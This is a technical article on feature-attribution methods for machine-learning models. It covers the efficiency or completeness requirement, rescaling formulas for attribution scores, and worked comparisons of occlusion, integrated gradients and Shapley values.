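# Rescaling attribution scores to sum to the model output, and its effect on comparisons between explanation methods

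## Attribution scores and the requirement that they sum to the output

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of input features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on an insurance application, and returns a number, such as a score for the label "cat" or an estimated premium. An attribution method gives each feature a score for its contribution to that number, and the vector of these scores is the attribution. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered the output.

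Dozens of methods now exist, and two of them can give quite different scores for the same prediction. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that ran six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Researchers therefore compare methods, and they often first rescale each method's scores, multiplying or shifting them until they add up to the model's output, measured from some reference point. Some methods produce scores that already add up to this total, but many do not.

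### The baseline and the total

A contribution is always relative to something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) write in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they at least implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the user has to choose a baseline to represent its absence. The baseline can be one reference input or a whole distribution of inputs.

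The usual baseline is a black image for image classifiers and a vector of zeros for text models. The choice is less obvious for other data. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used either the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of each sequence. Zero is a poor baseline for brain scans because a resting brain is rarely at zero activity, so Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, drew random baselines from the dataset.

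Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. The output difference is $f(x) - f(x')$, the amount by which the output moves between baseline and input. An attribution with scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ has the property of efficiency if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

When the baseline is a distribution, the average output over that distribution replaces $f(x')$, as in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores sum to roughly the output itself. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) includes this near-zero output in its definition of a baseline.

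The property has several names. Game theorists call it "efficiency" in connection with the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a conservation law. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, call it "completeness". Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, call it "summation-to-delta", a term that goes back to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). The delta is the difference between a neuron's activation and its activation on the reference input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses "local accuracy" and moves the baseline output to the other side of the equation, so that the baseline output plus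 the scores equals $f(x)$. Sarpong and Commey call the equation "the closest the field has to a universal target".

Part of the requirement's appeal is that it prevents a method from giving a score of zero to a feature that is solely responsible for a change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output difference is 1. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so a method that uses only the slope at the input gives the feature a score of zero. An efficient method must give it the whole output difference, because no other feature changed.

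Unlike the other versions, Bach and colleagues' version requires the scores to sum to $f(x)$ itself, with nothing subtracted. This requirement leads to a contradiction when the model is constant. If $f$ returns 5 for every input, no feature ever changes the output, so every feature is a null feature and should score zero, but the scores should also sum to 5. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) turns this example into a three-line proof that no method can both give null features zero and make the scores sum to $f(x)$ for every model. Subtracting a baseline output removes the contradiction, because the scores then have to sum to $5 - 5 = 0$, and all-zero scores meet both requirements.

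Without a reference point, the scores must also account for the model's constant term. In Bach and colleagues' example of a linear model with $V$ inputs and a constant term $b$, each input receives its own term plus $b/V$. A model consisting only of a non-zero constant would therefore give every input the same non-zero score, even though no input affects the output. Bach and colleagues did have a reference point in mind, namely inputs at which the classifier is undecided and $f = 0$. Measured from such a point, the output difference equals $f(x)$, but a constant model with a non-zero output has no such point.

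### Families of methods

Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. Gradient-times-input multiplies this derivative by the feature's value. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies the average by the feature's value minus its baseline value.

Relevance-propagation methods start with an amount at a neural network's output and work backwards, dividing each neuron's amount among the neurons that feed it until all of it is assigned to the input features. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output itself, while DeepLIFT starts with the difference between the output and its reference value.

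Perturbation methods replace features with baseline values and measure how the output changes, so they do not need access to the model's internals. Occlusion replaces one feature (or one image patch) at a time, while methods that estimate Shapley values replace many combinations of features.

### Shapley's axioms

Shapley asked how much of a group's earnings each player should get. A group $N$ of $n$ players can earn $v(N)$ together, and any smaller coalition $S$ can earn $v(S)$ by itself, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. When this is applied to a prediction, the features are the players. Then $v(S)$ is the change in the model's output from $f(x')$ when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, and $v(N)$ is the output difference.

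In their usual modern form the axioms are four:

- Efficiency: the players' scores sum to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's score in it is the same weighted sum of the player's scores in the two.

Sobolev's encyclopedia article *Shapley value* gives Shapley's own list, which has only three axioms because its efficiency axiom also covers null players. That axiom requires the scores within a coalition $T$ to sum to $v(T)$ whenever every group's earnings depend only on its members in $T$. Adding a null player to $T$ preserves this condition and leaves the coalition's earnings unchanged, so the null player's score must be zero.

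Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies the axioms for every game:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the amount player $i$ adds by joining coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the players arrive in random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average amount the player adds on arrival, taken over all orders.

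The argument for uniqueness is useful for the example below. It starts with a game that assigns 1 to any coalition containing all of some set $T$, and 0 to every other coalition. Players outside $T$ are null players, so they get zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they get $1/|T|$ each. Every game is a weighted sum of games of this type, so linearity fixes the scores in all of them.

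Efficiency plays a similar role in the theory of the newer methods. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up a score for each feature present, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, give absent features a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed uniqueness for integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to those claims, but it offers replacements, including one that still has completeness as an axiom, along with linearity, the null-feature condition and a form of symmetry.

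### A worked example

Take a model with four inputs,

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = x_1 x_2 + 2x_3,$$

in which $x_4$ does nothing. All four inputs equal 1 and the baseline is all zeros. The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the output difference is 3.

Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero. Without either $x_1$ or $x_2$, the product is zero and the output drops from 3 to 2, a loss of 1. Without $x_3$ the output drops to 1, a loss of 2, and without $x_4$ it stays at 3. The scores are (1, 1, 2, 0), and they sum to 4.

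For gradient-times-input, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals 1, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, also 1. The other two derivatives are 2 and 0. Every input is 1, so multiplying the derivatives by the inputs leaves them unchanged, and the scores are again (1, 1, 2, 0). They match the occlusion scores because this function is a straight line in each feature when the others are held fixed. On a curved function, the two methods generally give different scores.

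Both methods count the product twice, because it needs both factors and each factor gets full credit for its value of 1. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same situation to show why players cannot each receive what the group would lose without them. If only the full group earns anything, losing any member loses everything, and there is not enough money to pay each member the whole amount.

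Integrated gradients moves all four inputs together from 0 to 1. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = \alpha$, and its average over the path is

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same calculation gives $x_2$ a score of 0.5. The derivative for $x_3$ is 2 all along the path and the derivative for $x_4$ is 0, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0), which sum to 3.

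Feature $x_1$ adds 1 to coalitions that already contain $x_2$ and 0 to all others, so its Shapley value is the total weight of the coalitions that contain $x_2$. The coalitions $\{2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ have weight 2/24 each and $\{2,3,4\}$ has weight 6/24, which adds up to one half. This is also the fraction of orders in which $x_2$ arrives before $x_1$. By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets one half. Feature $x_3$ always adds 2 and $x_4$ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are also (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0).

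| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Two efficient methods can divide the same total differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives the whole output difference of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley values are one half each. Changing the baseline can also change the split. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients divides the total of 1 evenly with baseline (0, 0) but gives all of it to $x_2$ with baseline (1, 0).

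Efficiency is a single equation, and many unreasonable attributions satisfy it. In the four-input example, (0, 0, 0, 3) has the right sum but gives all the credit to the input that has no effect on the output. Bach and colleagues warned of this when they introduced their method. Their example was a rule that conserves the total but never gives an input a score of the opposite sign to the prediction, so it could never show evidence against "cat" in a picture that the model classifies as a cat.

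### Why people rescale

Occlusion satisfies three of Shapley's four axioms: it treats interchangeable features alike, gives null features zero and is linear in the model. It fails the fourth because its scores do not always sum to the model output. Rescaling the scores to the correct total does not generally satisfy all four axioms.

One reason to fix the total is to put different methods in common units. A raw gradient is measured in units of output per unit of input, so a length in centimetres has a gradient a hundred times smaller than the same length in metres, though the prediction is the same. Two methods can also differ only in scale. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, leaving aside adjustments for numerical stability, match gradient-times-input up to a scaling factor. Comparing their raw scores would make the two methods appear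 to disagree. Lelièvre and Chen wanted to add up scores over regions of the brain and compare the sums across models and across the quantities that the models predict, so they tied the total to a measure of each model's accuracy.

People also want to read scores as shares of a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when someone uses the output as a number and not just to pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. If the output of 3 above were a premium, $x_3$ would account for two thirds of it under the Shapley values. The occlusion scores would add up to 4, which is more than the whole premium.

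The third motive is to correct estimation error. Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over a limited number of steps. With the version of the sum that Lelièvre and Chen use, two steps give $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 0.75 each and a total of 3.5 across all inputs. With 32 steps, the number in their experiments, the total is about 3.03. The exact total is known to be 3, so scaling the estimates to match it seems harmless.

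Each occlusion score is already exact, even though the scores sum to 4 instead of 3. Multiplying them all by 3/4 makes them sum to 3, but it also lowers the score of $x_3$ from 2, its score under every method in the table, to 1.5. Setting $x_3$ alone to zero lowers the output by 2, which matches its raw score. Setting all four inputs to zero lowers the output by 3, which matches the sum of the rescaled scores. A test that removes features one at a time will therefore favour the raw scores, while a test that removes them all at once will favour the rescaled ones. This means rescaling may decide the result of a comparison between methods instead of making it fairer.

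## Measuring the gap and closing it: the rescaling formulas

Rescaling an attribution takes three steps. The user chooses the number the scores should sum to, computes how far the sum of the raw scores is from it, and applies a formula that removes the difference. The choice of number can determine whether the raw scores turn out too large or too small.

### Choosing the total

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the running example, $f = x_1x_2 + 2x_3$, is the logit of a classifier with two classes, and the probability of the explained class is $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Between baseline and input, the logit rises from 0 to 3, while the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.953. The attribution scores should therefore sum to 3 if they explain the logit and to 0.453 if they explain the probability, even though the model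 and the prediction are the same.

Occlusion gives these scores for the two outputs:

| Output | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum | Output difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Probability | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.365 | 0.453 | +0.088 |

Rescaling shrinks the logit scores, which add up to more than the total, and enlarges the probability scores, which add up to less. The probability scores fall short because the probability curve is nearly flat at a logit of 3, so removing one feature hardly lowers the probability, while removing all of them lowers it by more than the sum of the separate drops. The proportions also differ: $x_3$ scores twice as much as $x_1$ on logits and about three times as much on probabilities. No common factor turns one row into the other, so rescaling cannot make the scores comparable when one method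 explained logits and the other explained probabilities.

The choice of class also affects the scores. With two classes, one probability falls by as much as the other rises, so explaining the other class reverses the sign of every score. Logits are harder to compare across models when each network computes one per class, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. For example, logits of 3 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 1. If two networks produce these logits for an input and both have logits of 0 and 0 at the baseline, the output difference for the first class is 3 in one network and 4 in the other. The log-odds (the logarithm of a class's probability divided by the probability of all other classes) rise by 3 in both, so they are a safer choice for comparisons across models.

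When the baseline is a distribution, the total also depends on whether probabilities are averaged before or after they are converted, for example into log-odds. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which trains a neural network to estimate Shapley values quickly, averages the probability over replacement values for the missing features and then converts it. Two baseline inputs with logits of 0 and 2 have an average logit of 1, but their average probability is 0.690, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.80. For an input with a logit of 3, the total is 2 if the user averages logits and 2.2 if the user averages probabilities.

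Changing the baseline changes both the total and the gap. If every feature in the running example has a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0, the baseline output is 1.25 and the total is 1.75. Occlusion then gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sums to 2, and the gap shrinks from −1 to −0.25.

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of what a study should declare about its attributions. They present it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not as an agreed standard.

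| Item | What to declare |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data, and the single number that the scores explain |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display |
| R3 | The baseline, or the baseline distribution and the number of samples from it |
| R4 | How the method represents absent features or perturbs the input |
| R5 | The path or sampling scheme, with the number of steps or samples |
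| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and variance |
| R8 | Whether the scores change when someone randomises the model's weights or the training labels |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability |
| R10 | Known failure modes that apply to the setting |

Together, R1, R3 and R4 determine the total, but none of the ten items requires reporting the gap. Rescaling appears only in R2, where "normalized" is listed as a display choice alongside clipping, smoothing and recolouring. It should be more prominent, because rescaling can make one of the axioms in R6 hold and another fail, whereas recolouring a heatmap affects none of them.

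One of the two completed examples that Sarpong and Commey supply describes integrated gradients on an image classifier. It specifies the logit of the predicted class, a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, 200 integration steps and an integration error below 1%. It omits the model's output on the blurred image, so a reader cannot work out what the scores should sum to.

### Numerical and structural gaps

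The efficiency gap is $g = \Delta - s$, where $\Delta$ is the output difference and $s$ is the sum of the raw scores. The gap is negative when $s$ exceeds $\Delta$.

To find out whether a gap is numerical or structural, the user can increase the computation and see whether the gap closes. In the running example, the version of integrated gradients that overshot in the previous section has a gap of exactly $-1/m$ with $m$ steps. This gap shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows, so it is numerical. Occlusion has no step count to increase, so its gap of −1 is structural.

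For some methods, the gap has both a sampling part and a structural part. It then shrinks as the number of samples grows but levels off at a nonzero value, which is the structural part. A user cannot separate the two parts from a single run, which is a good reason to record the gap at several sample sizes before applying any formula.

Another common cause of a gap is comparing the scores with the total for a different output. In the running example, applying integrated gradients to the logit and comparing the sum of the scores with the change in probability gives a gap of about −2.55. More integration steps will not close this gap, and multiplying the scores by 0.15 would hide the mistake by making the sum match.

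A gap of zero does not prove that the scores are accurate. Some estimates of Shapley values average over a few random orders of the features instead of all of them. The contributions within any single order always sum to the total, so these estimates do too. With only the order $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$, the estimate is (0, 1, 2, 0), which has no gap even though the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each off by 0.5. Repeated runs with different random seeds would reveal the error.

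Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar order of checks when two methods disagree. The user checks that both explain the same output with the same features, then compares how they represent absent features and which baselines they use, and finally measures each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. A study should report that the methods themselves disagree only if all of this matches. Rescaling before these checks makes the totals agree whatever caused the disagreement.

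### Three formulas

Multiplicative rescaling multiplies every score by the same factor:

$$\phi_i \times \frac{\Delta}{s}.$$

Additive rescaling gives each of the $n$ features an equal share of the gap:

$$\phi_i + \frac{g}{n}.$$

A weighted version shares the gap in proportion to the absolute scores. With $a = \sum_j \lvert\phi_j\rvert$, it is

$$\phi_i + g\,\frac{\lvert\phi_i\rvert}{a}.$$

The weighted formula multiplies positive scores by $1 + g/a$ and negative scores by $1 - g/a$. If all scores have the same sign, it gives the same result as multiplicative rescaling. All three formulas are designed to make the scores sum to the required total, whereas optimal scaling multiplies every score by the common factor that makes the scores best predict changes in the output.

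Applied to the occlusion scores of the running example, where $\Delta = 3$, $s = 4$ and $g = -1$, they give:

| Scores | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Multiplicative or weighted | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Additive | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

None of the formulas recovers the Shapley values. They all lower the score of $x_3$, although the overshoot comes entirely from the double-counted product. Additive rescaling even gives a negative score to $x_4$, which has no effect on the model.

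The next table lists which features of the raw scores survive, assuming a gap other than zero and a total other than zero.

| Property | Multiplicative | Additive | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from highest to lowest | Kept if the factor is positive, reversed if negative | Kept | Kept if the gap is smaller in size than $a$ |
| Order by absolute value | Kept | Can change | Kept among scores of the same sign |
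| Signs | Kept if the factor is positive, all reversed if negative | Can change | Kept if the gap is smaller in size than $a$ |
| Zeros | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Ratios between scores | Kept | Lost | Kept among scores of the same sign |
| Differences between scores | Multiplied by the factor | Kept | Can change |
| Linearity in the model | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Cases with no result | Scores that sum to zero | None | Scores that are all zero |

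Ranking features by score is easy to confuse with ranking them by absolute score. Adding −1 to scores of 3 and −2 gives 2 and −3. The first feature still has the higher score, but the second now has the larger absolute score, so a heatmap that shows only absolute scores would reverse their order.

### When the formulas fail

Multiplicative rescaling is safe only when the sum of the raw scores is well away from zero and has the same sign as the output difference. Consider the model $f = x_1x_2 - kx_3$, again with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Occlusion gives $(1, 1, -k)$, which sums to $2 - k$, while the output difference is $1 - k$. Near $k = 2$ the sum is close to zero and the factor explodes:

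| Scores | $k = 1.9$ | $k = 2.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw occlusion | (1, 1, −1.9) | (1, 1, −2.1) |
| Multiplicative | (−9, −9, 17.1) | (11, 11, −23.1) |
| Additive | (0.67, 0.67, −2.23) | (0.67, 0.67, −2.43) |
| Weighted | (0.74, 0.74, −2.39) | (0.76, 0.76, −2.61) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5, −1.9) | (0.5, 0.5, −2.1) |

For $k = 1.9$ the factor is −9, so multiplicative rescaling reverses every sign, and the feature that lowers the output gets the largest positive score. For $k = 2.1$ the signs are right, but the scores are about ten times too large. At $k = 2$ the formula divides by zero. The results of the other two formulas barely change across these values of $k$. Multiplicative rescaling can especially distort averages over a dataset, because a few inputs whose scores sum to nearly zero before rescaling can outweigh all the others.

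All three formulas handle redundant features poorly. In $f = \max(x_1, x_2) - 0.2x_3$, either of the first two features is enough to keep the maximum at 1. Removing one of them doesn't change the output, so the occlusion scores are (0, 0, −0.2), while the output difference is 0.8. Multiplicative and weighted rescaling both give (0, 0, 0.8), and additive rescaling gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.13). All three assign a positive score to $x_3$, even though it lowers the output. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, −0.2). The occlusion scores omit the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and no formula that uses only the three scores and the total can determine which features should receive it.

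Additive rescaling can reverse a score's sign even without redundancy. The Banzhaf value is the average of what a player adds to each coalition, with all coalitions weighted equally. *The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value*, by Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro, gives a five-player game in which additive rescaling lowers the weakest player's score from 0.0375 to −0.0425.

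Alonso-Meijide and colleagues address this by subtracting the same amount from every player, but they don't let a score fall below what the player could earn alone, which they set to zero. With this floor, the occlusion scores of the running example become (0.67, 0.67, 1.67, 0), and the null feature keeps its zero. But a floor at zero makes no sense for attributions in which some features lower the output, and it doesn't keep null features at zero when the gap is positive. Another of their games has Banzhaf values of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and a total of 1. Additive rescaling adds 0.0625 to every score, including the null player's. The article gives the null player's new score as 0.1875, which cannot be right, because the four scores would then sum to 1.125.

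### Why no formula keeps everything

The losses in the property table follow from Shapley's theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Occlusion satisfies all of them except efficiency. Multiplicative and additive rescaling both add efficiency, and both keep symmetry because equal scores stay equal. Rescaled scores that differ from the Shapley values must therefore violate linearity or the null-feature axiom.

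Multiplicative rescaling keeps the null-feature property, because a score of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor. However, it violates linearity unless the raw method already produces a fixed multiple of the Shapley values. Additive rescaling keeps linearity, because the gap of a sum of two models is the sum of their gaps, but it violates the null-feature property.

The running example shows the loss of linearity. The model is the sum of $x_1x_2$ and $2x_3$, and the occlusion scores of each part can be rescaled separately. For the product, occlusion gives (1, 1, 0, 0), but the scores must sum to 1, so the factor is 1/2 and the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). For $2x_3$ the scores are (0, 0, 2, 0), which already have the right sum. Adding the two results gives (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0), the Shapley values, whereas rescaling the scores of the whole model at once gives (0.75, 0.75, 1.5, 0).

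In the simple games of Shapley's proof, which have a nonzero value only when a whole set of players is present, occlusion gives every member of the set the full value, and dividing by the size of the set yields the Shapley value. The correct factor is therefore 1/2 for a pair, 1/3 for a trio, and 1 for a single feature. Multiplicative rescaling applies one factor to every score, 3/4 in the example, which shrinks the pair's scores too little and $x_3$'s score too much.

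The same theorem explains why so many methods have a structural gap. A semivalue is a rule that averages what a player adds to coalitions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The Banzhaf value is a semivalue, and so is occlusion, which puts all the weight on the coalition of all other players. According to *Matrix approach to consistency of the additive efficient normalization of semivalues*, the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, so the scores from any other semivalue don't sum to the total for some model.

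### Additive rescaling as a projection

Additive rescaling also has a geometric meaning. The attributions that sum to $\Delta$ form a flat surface in the space of all attributions, called the efficient hyperplane. Suppose we look for the point $\psi$ on that surface that lies closest to the raw scores $\phi$. We have to minimise $\sum_i (\psi_i - \phi_i)^2$ subject to $\sum_i \psi_i = \Delta$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, the quantity to minimise is

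$$\sum_i (\psi_i - \phi_i)^2 + \nu\Bigl(\Delta - \sum_i \psi_i\Bigr).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\psi_i$ to zero gives $\psi_i = \phi_i + \nu/2$. Every score changes by the same amount, $\nu/2$, and since the changes must add up to $g$, each one is $g/n$.

Jethani and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix, but their solution there has a minus sign in front of the gap. With that sign, the scores in the running example would become (1.25, 1.25, 2.25, 0.25), which sum to 5, doubling the gap instead of closing it. The formula in the body of the paper and the training algorithm both have the correct plus sign. Anyone copying a rescaling formula can check it by summing the results once.

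The projection gives another proof of linearity. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) shows that minimising a squared distance under a linear constraint produces a linear rule if the starting point and the required total are linear in the game. The distance may weight features differently, as long as the weights are fixed in advance. The weighted formula above fails this condition because its weights are the scores, which change with the model. Faigle and Grabisch also prove the converse, that every linear rule solves some least-squares problem of this kind, so the result does not set additive rescaling apart from other linear rules.

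Jethani and colleagues call the additive formula "additive efficient normalization" and credit it to Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo's *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (1998). Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, trace additive rescaling further back, to a 1987 report by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman, and multiplicative rescaling to a 1979 article by Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley.

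What Ruiz and colleagues contributed was the general theory. They looked for efficient scores such that the sum of the members' scores comes as close as possible to what each coalition earns, with a weight for each coalition size. They also proved, as Zhang and colleagues recount, that every efficient, linear and symmetric rule has the form

$$\frac{v(N)}{n} + \sum_{S \ni i} \varrho_{|S|}\frac{v(S)}{|S|} - \sum_{S \not\ni i} \varrho_{|S|}\frac{v(S)}{n - |S|},$$

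where the sums run over the non-empty coalitions smaller than $N$. Each player starts with an equal share of the total, gains from the earnings of coalitions that include the player and loses from the earnings of coalitions that do not. Only the constants $\varrho_1, \dots, \varrho_{n-1}$ differ between rules. With four features, the Shapley value has the constants 1/4, 1/6 and 1/4, while additively rescaled occlusion has 0, 0 and 3/4.

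The zeros show that additively rescaled occlusion uses the model's output only with all features, with none, and with exactly one missing. Among all efficient attributions, it best predicts the output with one feature missing. The prediction for the output without feature $i$ is $f(x) - \psi_i$, so the error is the difference between $\psi_i$ and the occlusion score. The projection minimizes the sum of these squared errors subject to efficiency.

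### When the correction reduces the error

Suppose the raw scores $\phi$ estimate an attribution $t$ that sums to $\Delta$, such as the Shapley values. Additive rescaling, unlike the other two formulas, guarantees that the rescaled scores $\psi$ are at least as close to $t$ as the raw scores were.

For the proof, note that $\phi - \psi$ has the same entry, $-g/n$, for every feature. The entries of $\psi - t$ sum to zero, because $\psi$ and $t$ have the same total. The two vectors are therefore at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

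$$\|\phi - t\|^2 = \|\psi - t\|^2 + \|\phi - \psi\|^2 = \|\psi - t\|^2 + \frac{g^2}{n}.$$

The squared distance falls by exactly $g^2/n$, whatever $t$ is. In the running example, the occlusion scores (1, 1, 2, 0) have a squared distance of 0.5 from the Shapley values. After additive rescaling, each of the four scores differs from its Shapley value by 0.25, so the squared distance is 0.25. The reduction of 0.25 equals $g^2/n$ with $g = -1$ and $n = 4$.

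Multiplicative rescaling lowers the squared distance to 0.375 here, but it can also raise it. With $k = 1.9$ in the earlier model, the squared distance rises from 0.5 to more than 500.

The guaranteed improvement is often tiny. If the errors in the $n$ scores are independent, average zero and have the same variance, then $g^2/n$ is on average the squared error of a single feature, so the correction removes about $1/n$ of the total squared error. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each pixel as a feature, that is 1/50,176. The correction helps far more when the errors all have the same sign, and it removes them completely if they are all equal. In the experiments by Jethani and colleagues, applying it after training cut the average distance to the Shapley values from 0.0501 to 0.0406 on data with 12 features, but only from 0.0408 to 0.0407 on data with 96.

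When the gap comes from numerical error, adding computation is usually better than rescaling. In the running example, integrated gradients with two steps gives (0.75, 0.75, 2, 0), with a squared error of 0.125. Additive rescaling halves the squared error to 0.0625 but gives the null feature a score of −0.125. Using 32 steps instead reduces the squared error to 0.0005 and leaves the null feature at zero.

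The guarantee also depends on the target being efficient. The correction adds the same amount to every score, so it reduces the distance to a target exactly when the target's sum is closer to $\Delta$ than to the raw sum $s$. If the target is the drop in output when each feature alone is missing, occlusion already matches it exactly, and additive rescaling raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25 in the running example.

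## Gradient methods: integration steps, gradient-times-input and class activation maps

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, so its exact scores always sum to the difference in output between those two points. Gradient-times-input uses only the gradient at the input, which describes how the output changes near that point, so its scores have this sum only for certain models.

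### Why integrated gradients is efficient

Let $h(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from baseline to input. Then $h(0) = f(x')$ and $h(1) = f(x)$. Feature $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr).$$

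Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the output difference, $h(1) - h(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. On the right, the integral of each term is the integrated-gradients score of one feature, so the scores sum to the output difference.

The proof also works for curved paths, with each feature's own rate of change in place of the constant one. Every method that integrates gradients along a path from baseline to input is therefore complete, as Sundararajan and colleagues note. According to *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), changing the speed of travel along the same path leaves the exact integral unchanged, so it can affect the scores only through numerical error.

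The model must be continuous for the scores to sum to the change in output. A decision tree's output is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and the scores sum to zero however much the output changes. Neural networks with ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$, are continuous, but their gradient is undefined at some points. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, it is undefined along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software fills in a value there, and the scores come out as (0.5, 0.5) or (1, 0) depending on how the function is coded, though both have the right sum.

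### Step error and its repair

Software approximates the integral with a finite sum, so the scores may not add up to the output difference. For $f = x_1^2 + x_2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output difference is 2. Along the path, the derivative is $2\alpha$ with respect to $x_1$ and 1 with respect to $x_2$. Ten steps that use the gradient at their left-hand ends ($\alpha = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$) give scores of (0.9, 1), which sum to 1.9, instead of the exact (1, 1).

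Multiplicative rescaling turns these scores into about (0.947, 1.053). This corrects the sum but makes the score of $x_2$, which was exact, wrong. The rescaled scores also still rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, although the two contribute equally. Using more steps works better. With $m$ left-hand steps, the score of $x_1$ is $1 - 1/m$, so 100 steps give 0.99 and don't change the score of $x_2$.

A better integration rule can help even more. Taking gradients at the middle of each step gives exactly (1, 1) here, even with a single step. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that the midpoint rule is second-order accurate on smooth models, so doubling the steps cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half. The midpoint rule needs no more gradient evaluations than the left-hand rule.

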